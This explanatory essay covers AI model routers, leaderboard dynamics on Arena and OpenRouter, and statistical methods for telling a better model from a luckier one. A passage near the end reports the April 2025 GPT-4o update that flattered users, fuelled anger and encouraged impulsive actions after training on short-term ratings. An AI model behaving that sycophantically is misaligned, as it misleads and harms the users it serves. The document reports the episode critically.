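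The router still had a large effect on what people used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave shortly after the launch. Use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Because a change of default raised use so quickly, the earlier low figures are weak evidence of how much people would have liked the reasoning models.

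In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, gives several reasons:

- A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.
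- OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.
- The Decoder itself points to cost, since the router sent more requests to expensive models.

The only aim stated in the official announcement, as quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, was "to maximise choice".

None of these reasons involves early luck, and one of them, cost, has nothing to do with satisfaction. If free users preferred quick answers, the fast model satisfied them more often and deserved its traffic, even if the reasoning model was more accurate. But daily use is a doubtful measure of satisfaction, because someone who gets a complete answer on Monday may have no reason to come back on Tuesday.

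The withdrawal did make the measurement loop more of a concern. Free users now rate the reasoning model only if they have chosen it, and these are probably people with hard questions and some patience. Their ratings wouldn't show how the model would do with everybody else. A shortage of ratings is unlikely in such a large service. If a service had 100 million requests a day, sent 1% of them to a model and got ratings on 3% of those, it would collect 30,000 ratings of that model daily.

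### What ChatGPT does now

OpenAI kept moving towards speed and manual choice. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 after observing that users preferred faster responses, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In March it moved automatic switching for paying users into a settings menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes routing as a long-standing source of frustration. The router hadn't always picked the most capable model, and some users suspected OpenAI of quietly sending expensive requests to cheaper ones.

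By late October 2026, paying ChatGPT users set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, while a larger model, GPT-6 Astra, handles Pro. Free and Go users get Luna and can press a Think button for harder questions, which makes Luna think more without switching models. Business customers can still let ChatGPT decide when to think for longer.

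OpenAI had said at the launch of GPT-5 that it planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one, so it would probably have needed the router less anyway. A router that only chooses how long a single model thinks can't favor one model over another. It could still underestimate the value of longer thinking and stop trying it, and the same statistics would apply.

OpenAI also moved traffic for reasons unrelated to ratings. In 2025 it had the router send conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. That October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts, judged that it now handled these conversations just as well as the reasoning models, and routed them there instead. A router that learned only from users' reactions might have taken a long time to detect the improvement, and might have served distressed users poorly in the meantime.

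### New models that inherit their predecessors' users

A new model in ChatGPT usually gets its first traffic by default. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. When it released GPT-6, it automatically switched anyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model, and only people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model.

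This keeps new models from going untried, at least when they are OpenAI's own. It also means that traffic depends more on a position in the menu than on which model fills it, and an outside developer's model can't take over that position, however good it is.

Low use can also lead a company to retire a model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of removing older models "with limited usage". By then only paying users could reach the two models, and only through the settings, which must partly explain their low use. Their successors were probably better, so few users are likely to have lost much. But a better model that had lost its users through bad luck would show the same low usage, and retiring it would make that loss permanent.

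Users' attachment to GPT-4o, an early favourite, protected it only temporarily. OpenAI brought the model back to ChatGPT in August 2025 after users protested its removal, but retired it six months later.

### Max, a router with an independent source of votes

Arena runs a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Max, the router it released in February 2026, draws on more than five million of these votes. According to Arena, a test version came first on its overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. Another version, of the kind Arena made the default, also took speed into account. It scored 1495 and began answering more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

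Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, on a scale where a model that leads another by d points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of five points means winning about 50.7% of the time, so users gave up almost nothing for the shorter wait.

Max sometimes sends most of its traffic to one model. When Arena extended Max to images, code and search, it sent 62% of test prompts about pictures to gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Sending the other 38% elsewhere raised Max's score by 12 points, to 3 points above the best single model. If the 12 points are a gain over always using gpt-5.2-chat-latest, that model scored about nine points below the best one. Its speed probably explains why it got most of the traffic, since Max was also more than 20 seconds faster than the best model.

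Max can choose only among models that were available when Arena last trained it, so a new model gets no traffic from Max until Arena's next periodic update. In the meantime, the model can collect votes in Arena's ordinary contests, where Max doesn't choose the models.

This separation weakens the measurement loop considerably, because as long as Arena includes a model in contests, people keep voting on it even if Max rarely picks it. Max's chances of correcting a mistake therefore depend on how Arena allocates those contests.

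### How Arena allocated its contests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers on Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena, between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals.

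Among about 5,800 contests collected in early 2025, OpenAI and Google each had a model that took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests. The highest daily share for any one model was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

With ten times as many votes, a model's score is about three times as precise but no higher on average. Arena's formula also adjusts for how often it selects each model. So a model that is rarely selected in the measurement loop has an uncertain score, but not necessarily a low one, and is in a much better position than a model dropped by a greedy router.

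Unequal selection matters more in the training loop because developers can learn from the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of Arena's data went to developers of proprietary models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google, while 83 models with published weights received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A developer that hosted its own model for Arena could keep every prompt the model received. If another company hosted the model, the developer could often get only public data or ask Arena for a fifth of the data involving its models.

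#### How much the extra data is worth

To find out how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with the same amount of training, varying only the share of the data that came from Arena. An AI judge compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

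| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, where a model gets better at Arena but not at much else. But for a router that learns from user satisfaction, pleasing Arena's users would count as a real improvement if the router's own users were similar.

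The gains also shrink quickly. Raising the share of Arena data in training from 0 to 30 percent added 19 points to the win rate, and raising it from 30 to 70 percent added only 7 more. In Arthur's model, rivals can share a market if the gains from further use run out. These results suggest that the gains do run out, but three training runs are too few to establish it.

A developer with little traffic may also be able to catch up using public data. Each version trained on roughly 166,000 examples, counting any repeats, so the version with 30% Arena data used about 50,000 from Arena. One public dataset that Singh and colleagues used contains 100,000 contests.

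However, public data are older, and recent data have some value. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large share of one month's traffic therefore sees some of the next month's prompts in advance.

#### The same model, four places apart

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Given the margins of error, two identical models would end up at least that far apart about 27% of the time.

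Developers could exploit this kind of luck by privately testing several versions and publishing only the one that scores highest. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores as uncertain as those of the two copies, the highest score would typically be about 22 points too high by luck alone.

That advantage fades if voting continues. Once three-quarters of the model's votes have come after the selection, only about five or six of the 22 points should be left. People who chose the model because of its early rank may keep using it after the advantage has faded.

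### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena disputed several of these findings. It said the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were no evidence that either was better. That is correct, but it also means that luck alone decided which ranked higher. Arena estimated that private testing added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this benefit fell to zero as new votes came in. This fits the calculation above, because luck affects a score less when it is based on more votes.

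Arena also objected that the training experiment doesn't prove a model would gain as much with Arena's human voters, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. It said that open models made up 40.9% of its contests and that an early figure of 8.8% had left out models such as Llama. The published paper gives 29.7% and 8.9% for the two kinds of open model, a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

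Both sides agree that Arena selects the best models more often. Arena said it does this regardless of who made the models, to improve its users' experience. A model that does well therefore gets more traffic and gives its developer more data to learn from, which starts the training loop.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena, then called LMArena, promised a public list of retired models from June 2025 and all the votes behind the leaderboard from July. Under the April 2026 policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models normally had an equal chance of selection, but Arena could select new or leading ones more often. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the general rule and allows adjustments for users' experience, but doesn't mention new or leading models.

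Running extra contests for new models is a form of exploration that helps them build a reliable record quickly. When the extra contests go to leading models instead, they mostly make a well-known record slightly more precise and give the leaders more data.

Under both versions, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and Arena marks a score as preliminary if people voted on the model before its release. If two models ten points apart had 1,000 votes each, the worse one would still rank higher about a quarter of the time. Developers may still test several versions in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to a few private tests at once, perhaps three.

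### Do a model's first users stay?

OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that passed through it. The data cover only models that users chose themselves, not models that a router chose for them.

For each of eight models, the researchers grouped users by the month they first used it and counted how many came back in later months. Most users left quickly, but a few early groups stayed much longer. About 40% of those who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were active five months later, as were about 40% of those who first used Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The researchers call such groups "foundational" and report substantially lower retention in later groups.

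The five-month figures can't support much of that comparison because the data end in November 2025. If the month of first use counts as month zero, the June group reached month five only in November, and later groups hadn't reached it. For Claude, only the June group could be compared with the May group at month five. The other comparisons must rest on shorter periods.

Aubakirova and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Cinderella "Glass Slipper" effect. When a new model is the first that can do a task some users need done, those users build their software around it and then have little reason to switch.

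Habit could produce the same pattern. A developer who has spent weeks adapting instructions and tests to one model may stay with it even when a rival would do the job better. Usage records don't show whether a developer stayed for this reason or because the model was ideal for the work.

Timing alone could also explain a large difference between early and late groups. Suppose both groups have the same habits and needs, and 10% of users leave each month until a better model appears, then 40% leave each month after that. If the better model arrives six months after launch, 59% of the launch group will still be using the original model five months after they started. Among people who started four months after launch, only about 17% will still be using it after five months, because the better model arrived two months after they started.

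A head start isn't enough by itself to keep users. None of the early groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users stayed unusually long. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried the alternatives and found them worse, which would suggest choice rather than inertia, but the researchers could see only when people used each model, not why.

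To measure the role of luck, researchers would have to assign similar developers a first model at random and see which models they were using months later. Whatever the role of luck, 40% retention is limited lock-in. Three in five users had stopped using the model within five months, and the rest may have moved most of their work elsewhere, since an occasional request is enough to count as active.

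Since August 2026, OpenAI has used retention to rank plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software. The ranking gives priority to plugins that people keep using after they install them. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it uses the share of people who keep using a plugin or the number who do. Using the number would favour plugins that are already popular.

### Turnover among open models

The same OpenRouter data contain the strongest evidence against lasting leads. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models together handled more than half of the tokens sent to open models. A year later, no open model had more than about a quarter, and five to seven had substantial shares. The developer MiniMax went from no traffic to a significant amount within three months. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of all weekly use to nearly 30% in some weeks.

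DeepSeek's models still handled 14.4 trillion tokens over the whole year, more than twice as many as those of Qwen, the next-largest family of open models. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's steady releases and say that developers who stopped improving their models tended to lose ground. As with ChatGPT, the developer kept its lead longer than its individual models did.

This turnover shows that many OpenRouter users try new models. They are mostly developers, who can read about a release and test it the same day, so they may be much more willing to try new models than the average assistant user.

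The audience loop is harder to judge. More than 80% of the use of Anthropic's Claude on OpenRouter was for programming and other technical work, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. A router that learned from these users' ratings without looking at the prompts would in effect be comparing programmers' opinions with those of people writing stories. But this difference in use could have arisen without early routing, because the models may have had different strengths from the start.

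The way a model is distributed can quickly change who uses it. Programming dominated the use of xAI's models until late November 2025, when technology, role-play and academic subjects gained noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to xAI offering a model free in some consumer apps. Such a change might well have altered the model's ratings even if its answers stayed the same.

Free access is also one way for an unlucky model's owner to win back users, which fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Ordinary discounts may do less. Across the models on OpenRouter, those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But the expensive models were often better, so we can't tell from this comparison how much use a given model would gain if its owner cut the price.

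### Many people use several assistants

People who use several assistants can notice when a rival to their usual one improves. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Of the 170 who fully reported which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Most were daily users and many were software developers or students, so the general public probably tries fewer assistants.

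One assistant can keep most of the traffic even when people use several. In June 2026, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of American users, and Gemini was second with 25%. Claude had 7% overall but about a third of coding tasks. People seem to do some of their own routing, sending particular kinds of work to a smaller rival while keeping their usual assistant.

ChatGPT's early lead does harm only if its users would be happier with another assistant. In Awan and colleagues' survey, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. If the three are equally good, ChatGPT's lead is like that of VHS over an equally good Beta. But people rated only the assistants they had chosen to use, and Claude received only 45 ratings, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1.

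Habit may also have affected the survey's ratings. The 100 people whose first assistant was ChatGPT gave it an average rating of 4.16, while the 39 who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which people judge later products against the first one they used.

Selection could account for much of the gap. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so not rated it. People who started with another assistant may still prefer that one and use ChatGPT only for a few tasks. The survey would then show a large gap even if the order in which people tried the assistants had no effect on their opinions.

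Attachment also seems to have limits. When asked what they would do if the price rose by 25%, 43.5% of paying ChatGPT users said they would keep their plan and 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor. The rest said they would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools. These answers are intentions, and fewer users may actually switch, since switching is often harder than saying you will.

### The missing records from routers

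People who choose their own model can read reviews, follow a friend's advice or try something new out of curiosity. A greedy router does none of this, so the turnover on OpenRouter and the loyalty of ChatGPT's users are equally weak evidence about whether a neglected model would recover inside such a router.

OpenAI and Arena have both described what their routers learn from, but neither appears to have published the records that would show whether early leaders kept their place on its service. Those records would include how likely the router was to pick each model, how that changed after the first ratings, and what happened when a model with a poor start got more traffic. No one has publicly compared several copies of the same router that started with different early ratings, the way Music Lab compared its eight worlds of songs.

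Arena comes closest to publishing the data needed to answer this question. In its 2025 policy, it promised to release all the votes behind its leaderboard, though in later versions it promises only part of its data. With enough of those votes, outsiders could check whether models that did badly in their first thousand votes later rose in the rankings, but not whether Max ever tried those models again.

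## Can usage data tell a better model from a luckier one?

Suppose a router has sent 80% of its traffic to model A for a year. A may satisfy more users than its rivals, or it may have had a lucky first week that later traffic reinforced. A longer record of traffic won't show which is true. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that any record produced by lasting differences in quality could also come from a process in which all competitors start out equal and past success leads to more success.

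### Two explanations for every record

The Pólya urn is the simplest example. If it starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of drawing red, red and black, in that order, is

1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

Now replace the urn with a biased coin that has a red side and a black side. Someone secretly picks its probability p of landing red, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then tosses it repeatedly. Averaged over all values of p, the chance of the same sequence is

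∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The two processes also agree on every other sequence. Both give any particular sequence of r reds and b blacks a probability of r! b! / (r + b + 1)!. So no statistical test can tell a collection of urns from a collection of coins, even though the coins differ from the start and the urns don't.

After two reds, for example, the chance of a third is 3/4 in both cases. In the urn, three of the four balls are now red. The coin hasn't changed, but two reds suggest that p is high, and the average value of p given those two reds is 3/4.

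The general proof uses the same idea. For any process driven by fixed differences in quality, we can calculate the probability of each next outcome given everything that came before. A second process with no hidden quality can then imitate the first by using those probabilities directly. Hidden differences can also imitate any reinforcement process, and any mixture of the two explanations can fit equally well.

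Gelastopoulos and colleagues apply this to a well-known model of scientific careers, in which each scientist has a fixed talent for writing highly cited papers. They built a counterpart in which all scientists start out equal and each paper's expected success depends on the average success of the scientist's earlier papers. The two models fit the records of 2,908 scientists equally well.

If quality is fixed and nothing else changes, the order of good and bad results shouldn't matter, which researchers can test by checking whether similar results cluster together. But the Pólya urn, in which each success makes another more likely, also passes this test, so a pass doesn't rule out reinforcement. A failure doesn't prove reinforcement either, since the data from Music Lab's independent group failed even though its members couldn't see what others had downloaded.

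The paper suggests two ways to distinguish quality from luck. Researchers can give some competitors a random boost and measure how long its effect lasts, as van de Rijt's team did with donations on Kickstarter. They can also look for traits that success couldn't have caused, such as a model's benchmark scores before launch. If models with higher scores consistently get more traffic, quality, or something correlated with it, explains at least part of the difference.

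### Why ratings can reveal more than traffic

A router's operator also has the advantage of choosing which model answers each request. If it randomly assigns the same kinds of request to A and B, neither model's past popularity affects the requests it gets. If A then satisfies 70% of users and B 60%, with enough ratings to rule out chance, A is the better model, even if B has had 95% of the traffic until now.

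This shows which model is better today, but not why. Early luck may have made A better, through the training loop or the audience loop.

### What distorts ratings

Without such a lottery, raw averages can be badly misleading because the router may send the models different requests. Suppose half of all requests are hard. A satisfies 90% of users on easy requests and 60% on hard ones, while B satisfies 85% and 50%. A is better at both, but if the router has learned to send A 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones, and B the rest, A's average is 66% and B's is 78%.

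Users may also be more likely to rate one model than the other. Suppose A satisfies 70% of users and B 60%, and 2% of each model's satisfied users leave a rating. A is slow, so its dissatisfied users are more annoyed, and 6% of them leave a rating, compared with 3% of B's. Only 44% of A's ratings are then positive, compared with 50% of B's.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) tries to correct for some users being more likely to leave ratings than others in the logs of a health-coaching assistant. It predicts how likely each user was to leave a rating, then gives more weight to ratings from people who were unlikely to. Given one rated turn and one unrated turn, it would assign the rated one a higher chance of being rated about 71% of the time. But such a correction can use only what the operator can observe. If annoyance itself makes people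 rate, the operator would need to know how annoyed the users who left no rating were.

Users' standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes in which people compared two answers and could reject both, which they did 17% of the time. The share of votes rejecting both rose. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, the paper attributes the rest of the rise to stricter voters. An established model with many old ratings may therefore look better than an equally good new model. Comparing ratings from the same weeks avoids this.

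#### Averages that are too low

A router that favours successful models produces average ratings that tend to be too low, even if every user rates every answer and all requests are alike. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for a broad class of methods that includes greedy, epsilon-greedy and UCB algorithms.

Their smallest example uses three ratings. Suppose model A satisfies 70% of users and model B satisfies 60%. The router tries each model once, then sends the third request to the one with the better rating, or to A if they tie.

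| First ratings | Probability | Who answers the third request | A's average afterwards, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good, B either | 0.70 | A | 85% |
| A bad, B good | 0.18 | B | 0% |
| A bad, B bad | 0.12 | A | 35% |

A's expected average is 0.70 × 85% + 0.18 × 0% + 0.12 × 35% = 63.7%, more than six points below its true rate. B's is also too low, at 56.4%. Another rating tends to correct a lucky start, but A often doesn't get another rating after an unlucky start.

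A greedy router's averages stay too low even as it collects more data. In a simulation by Nie and colleagues with two options whose true values were 1.0 and 0.75, the averages were still about 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds. UCB did better because it kept returning to the best option until that option's average was accurate.

An operator who looks only at the current leader makes the opposite error and overestimates its true rate. In the three-rating example, the model that finishes with the better average has an expected average of 84% but an expected true rate of only about 67%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) explain the difference in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* Any given model's average tends to be too low, but the leader has probably been lucky.

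They also give an exact formula for the first error. It holds for any routing rule, as long as the operator decides in advance which model to measure. If N is the number of ratings that model receives,

expected average − true rate = −Cov(average, N) / E[N],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if better averages go with more ratings. One consequence is useful when an operator runs many copies of a router. If it adds up all of A's good ratings across the copies and divides by all of A's ratings, lucky and unlucky starts get their proper weight. In the example, A receives 1.82 ratings per copy on average, of which 1.274 are good, and 1.274 / 1.82 is exactly 70%.

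An operator with only one copy can split its data. Each time the router picks a model, the operator collects two ratings, using the first to guide the router and saving the second to measure quality. The average of the saved ratings is unbiased but uses only half the data. In small simulated trials by Nie and colleagues, its typical error was slightly larger than that of an ordinary average. A method that modelled the router's decisions removed at least 80% of the bias and usually reduced the total error, but it required adding some randomness to those decisions.

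### Weighting each rating by its propensity

A router that records its propensities can correct for the requests it chose to send to each model. The inverse-propensity estimate of A's satisfaction rate is

(1/N) × Σ [rating / propensity of A],

where N is the number of rated requests for all models together, and the sum covers the requests that A answered. A good rating counts as one and a bad rating as zero. If A had only a 20% chance of getting a request, its rating counts five times, because it also stands in for four similar requests that A probably didn't get.

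Here is the earlier example with 500 easy and 500 hard requests, all of them rated.

| | Requests answered | Propensity | Satisfied users | Satisfied users / propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 100 | 0.2 | 90 | 450 |
| A, hard | 400 | 0.8 | 240 | 300 |
| B, easy | 400 | 0.8 | 340 | 425 |
| B, hard | 100 | 0.2 | 50 | 250 |

Dividing by the 1,000 requests gives A (450 + 300) / 1,000 = 75% and B (425 + 250) / 1,000 = 67.5%. These are the rates each model would achieve if it answered every request, so A is ahead again.

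Now suppose the router never sends easy requests to A. A answers all 500 hard ones, each with a propensity of 1, and satisfies 300 users. The estimate is 300 / 1,000 = 30%, far below A's true 75%. A has no ratings on easy requests that could be given extra weight, so the formula in effect counts all 500 easy requests as failures. More data reduce random error but leave this kind of error unchanged, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. A greedy router gives every model but the one it ranks highest a propensity of zero, so weighting can't correct the router's records.

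Very small propensities cause a milder problem by making estimates noisy. Suppose a model satisfies 70% of users and has a 2.5% chance of answering any given request. With 10,000 rated requests, the estimate of its satisfaction rate is typically off by about five percentage points, compared with about one point if its propensity were 50%. In the trials by Nie and colleagues, with 8 to 40 observations each, weighting removed the bias but made the average squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large.

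Some of this error comes from dividing by the number of ratings the model was expected to receive rather than the number it did receive. A common alternative divides by the sum of the weights. In the 2.5% example, this reduces the typical error to about three points, the same as for a plain average of 250 ratings. The health-coaching study uses this version for its automatic measures of success.

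Good records also let an operator evaluate a new router before launching it. The operator takes old requests and gives more weight to those where the new router would have been more likely than the old one to pick the model that was used. In a simulated recommender with 10,000 items, Douglas and colleagues wanted to evaluate a system that would use only the ten best. Collecting 1,000 observations from the ten most promising items gave as accurate an answer as 100,000 spread equally across all items. A router with five models gains much less from this targeting. Douglas and colleagues also found that picking each model with equal probability minimises the worst possible error when the operator doesn't know which new router it will want to evaluate.

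These methods work best when each request stands alone. When an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, the model used for one step affects the steps that follow. *The Replay Gap* (2026) shows that using old logs to estimate the effect of switching models in such tasks can give wrong results, because the logs record what followed the original model's action. An operator can avoid this by randomly assigning a model to each whole task and judging the final result.

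### Randomised traffic

An operator that sets aside some traffic and divides it equally at random doesn't need to weight the resulting ratings, because the models get comparable requests and the number of ratings each one gets doesn't depend on how well it does. The operator should also decide in advance when to stop. If it tested a model that satisfies 60% of users and stopped at the first good rating, the model's recorded satisfaction rate would average 77% over many such tests, according to a formula from Shin and colleagues.

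Many routers explore less over time, which makes later comparisons less precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that show users two answers and ask which is better. Usually, four times as many requests halve the error in an estimate of how often one model beats another. The paper proves that no well-behaved estimate can improve at this rate if the chance of comparing the two models falls towards zero. Estimates may still improve, but more slowly. With SLARouter's schedule, for instance, 10,000 times as many requests would reduce the error about 32-fold instead of 100-fold.

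An AI judge can help estimate user satisfaction more precisely without collecting more human ratings. Suppose a judge approves 80% of model A's answers to 100,000 unrated requests. On 1,000 other answers that users also rated, the judge approves 81% and the users approve 72%. The judge's approval rate is nine points higher than the users', so a reasonable estimate of A's satisfaction rate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

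Sargent and colleagues' method gives the judge less weight wherever its predictions don't help. In simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But unless the judge is perfect, the operator still needs a steady flow of human ratings to correct it.

### Blind paired votes

Asking people to compare two answers removes some of the remaining problems, because a difficult request or a strict voter affects both models equally. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site now called Arena hid the models' names and filtered out conversations that mentioned one, so voters couldn't simply favour a famous or popular model.

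The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into the scores that make the observed results most likely. These scores make it possible to compare AI models that have faced different opponents. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. A model that wins only 45% of its contests against strong rivals can therefore rank above one that wins 60% against weak ones.

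People's preferences don't always follow this pattern, and when they don't, the scores depend on how often the site pairs each two models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, the models get equal scores. If A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A ends up about 60 points above B on Arena's scale, and more votes won't close the gap. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site picks that pair, which makes the scores equal again.

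Luck can still decide close contests. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, Arena had so few votes on mathematics that the top model's true rank could plausibly have been anything from 1 to 29. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which model comes first. A router's operator should therefore treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied and keep testing them.

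A router that reads prompts also needs more than an overall score. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues that a single ranking serves people poorly when their tasks and tastes differ. Separate rankings would help, but each would be based on fewer votes.

### Running the same router several times

All these methods measure which model is better, but they don't show whether luck determined which one got the traffic. To find out, an operator could run several copies of the same router, as Music Lab did with its worlds of songs.

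Suppose an operator starts 20 copies of its router with the same models, settings and prior information. Each copy gets a different seed, the number that determines its sequence of random choices. The operator randomly assigns each user to one copy, keeps the copies' ratings separate, and doesn't update the models during the test. A separate group of users gets each model equally often, which shows which one is better.

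After 100,000 requests per copy, the operator compares the models' traffic shares. Suppose A gets 97.5% of requests in 17 copies but only 2.5% in the other three. A's share then differs by about 25 percentage points, on average, between any two copies. If all the copies had settled on the same shares, random routing choices alone would produce an average difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. The copies have the same users, models and rules apart from chance, so the large spread must come from luck that the routers amplified.

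The separate group shows whether that luck harmed users. If A and B satisfy equally many users there, the three unusual copies did no harm, but if A satisfies ten percentage points more, users of those copies lost out. In that case, the operator would keep the copies running to see whether the three recover, because a large spread that keeps shrinking indicates slow correction rather than lock-in.

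Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence. They may all favour the same wrong model, perhaps because they started with the same misleading benchmark. There may also be too few copies to reveal a rare failure. If a greedy router has an 11% risk of getting stuck, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 90% with 20 copies but only about 61% with eight. If the risk is 1%, an operator needs about 230 copies for a 90% chance. Even if none of 20 copies fails, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 14%.

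To make the test more sensitive, the operator could give ten copies 20 invented good ratings for A and the other ten copies 20 for B. Suppose that after 100,000 requests A averages 80% of the traffic in the first group and 60% in the second. If a difference that large would be unlikely by chance, the invented ratings caused it. This is the random boost that Gelastopoulos and colleagues recommend, applied to a router.

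The design also affects which feedback loops the test can detect. Assigning new users at random prevents the audience loop, because a copy that pleases programmers doesn't attract more of them. To include that loop, the operator could assign people invited by an existing user to the same copy as that user. To include the training loop, the operator would have to train separate versions of the models on each copy's conversations, which would be very expensive.

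Splitting the traffic also slows learning. Each of 20 copies gets only a twentieth of the ratings, so the copies resemble the full router at a much earlier stage. Replaying recorded answers through thousands of simulated copies avoids this slowdown, but it tests only the measurement loop.

### Satisfaction is not the same as quality

A perfectly fair comparison shows which model users like more, but that model doesn't always serve them better. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

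Bad luck in the ratings doesn't explain this. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched the update because users liked it in A/B tests, even though some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which weakened the main reward. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

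This happened in training, but a router that learned from the same ratings would probably have sent the flattering version more traffic. More exploration would only have confirmed that people liked it. To detect the problem, the operator would need a different measure, such as asking randomly chosen users a week later whether they still thought the advice was good.

Style can influence ratings too. Arena adjusts for this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between answers in length and in the number of headers, list items and bold passages. This lowers the score of a model that wins mainly by writing longer answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

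The best evidence from 2026 suggests that style matters, but that adjusting for it doesn't necessarily reveal quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare unnamed models. After accounting for the model and the other measured features, the study found that a typical difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which in an otherwise even contest means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. For a typical difference in variety of vocabulary, the equivalent share was 53.9%.

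Small advantages like these can change rankings considerably when many models are close. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. In July 2026, the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first on its live ranking and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

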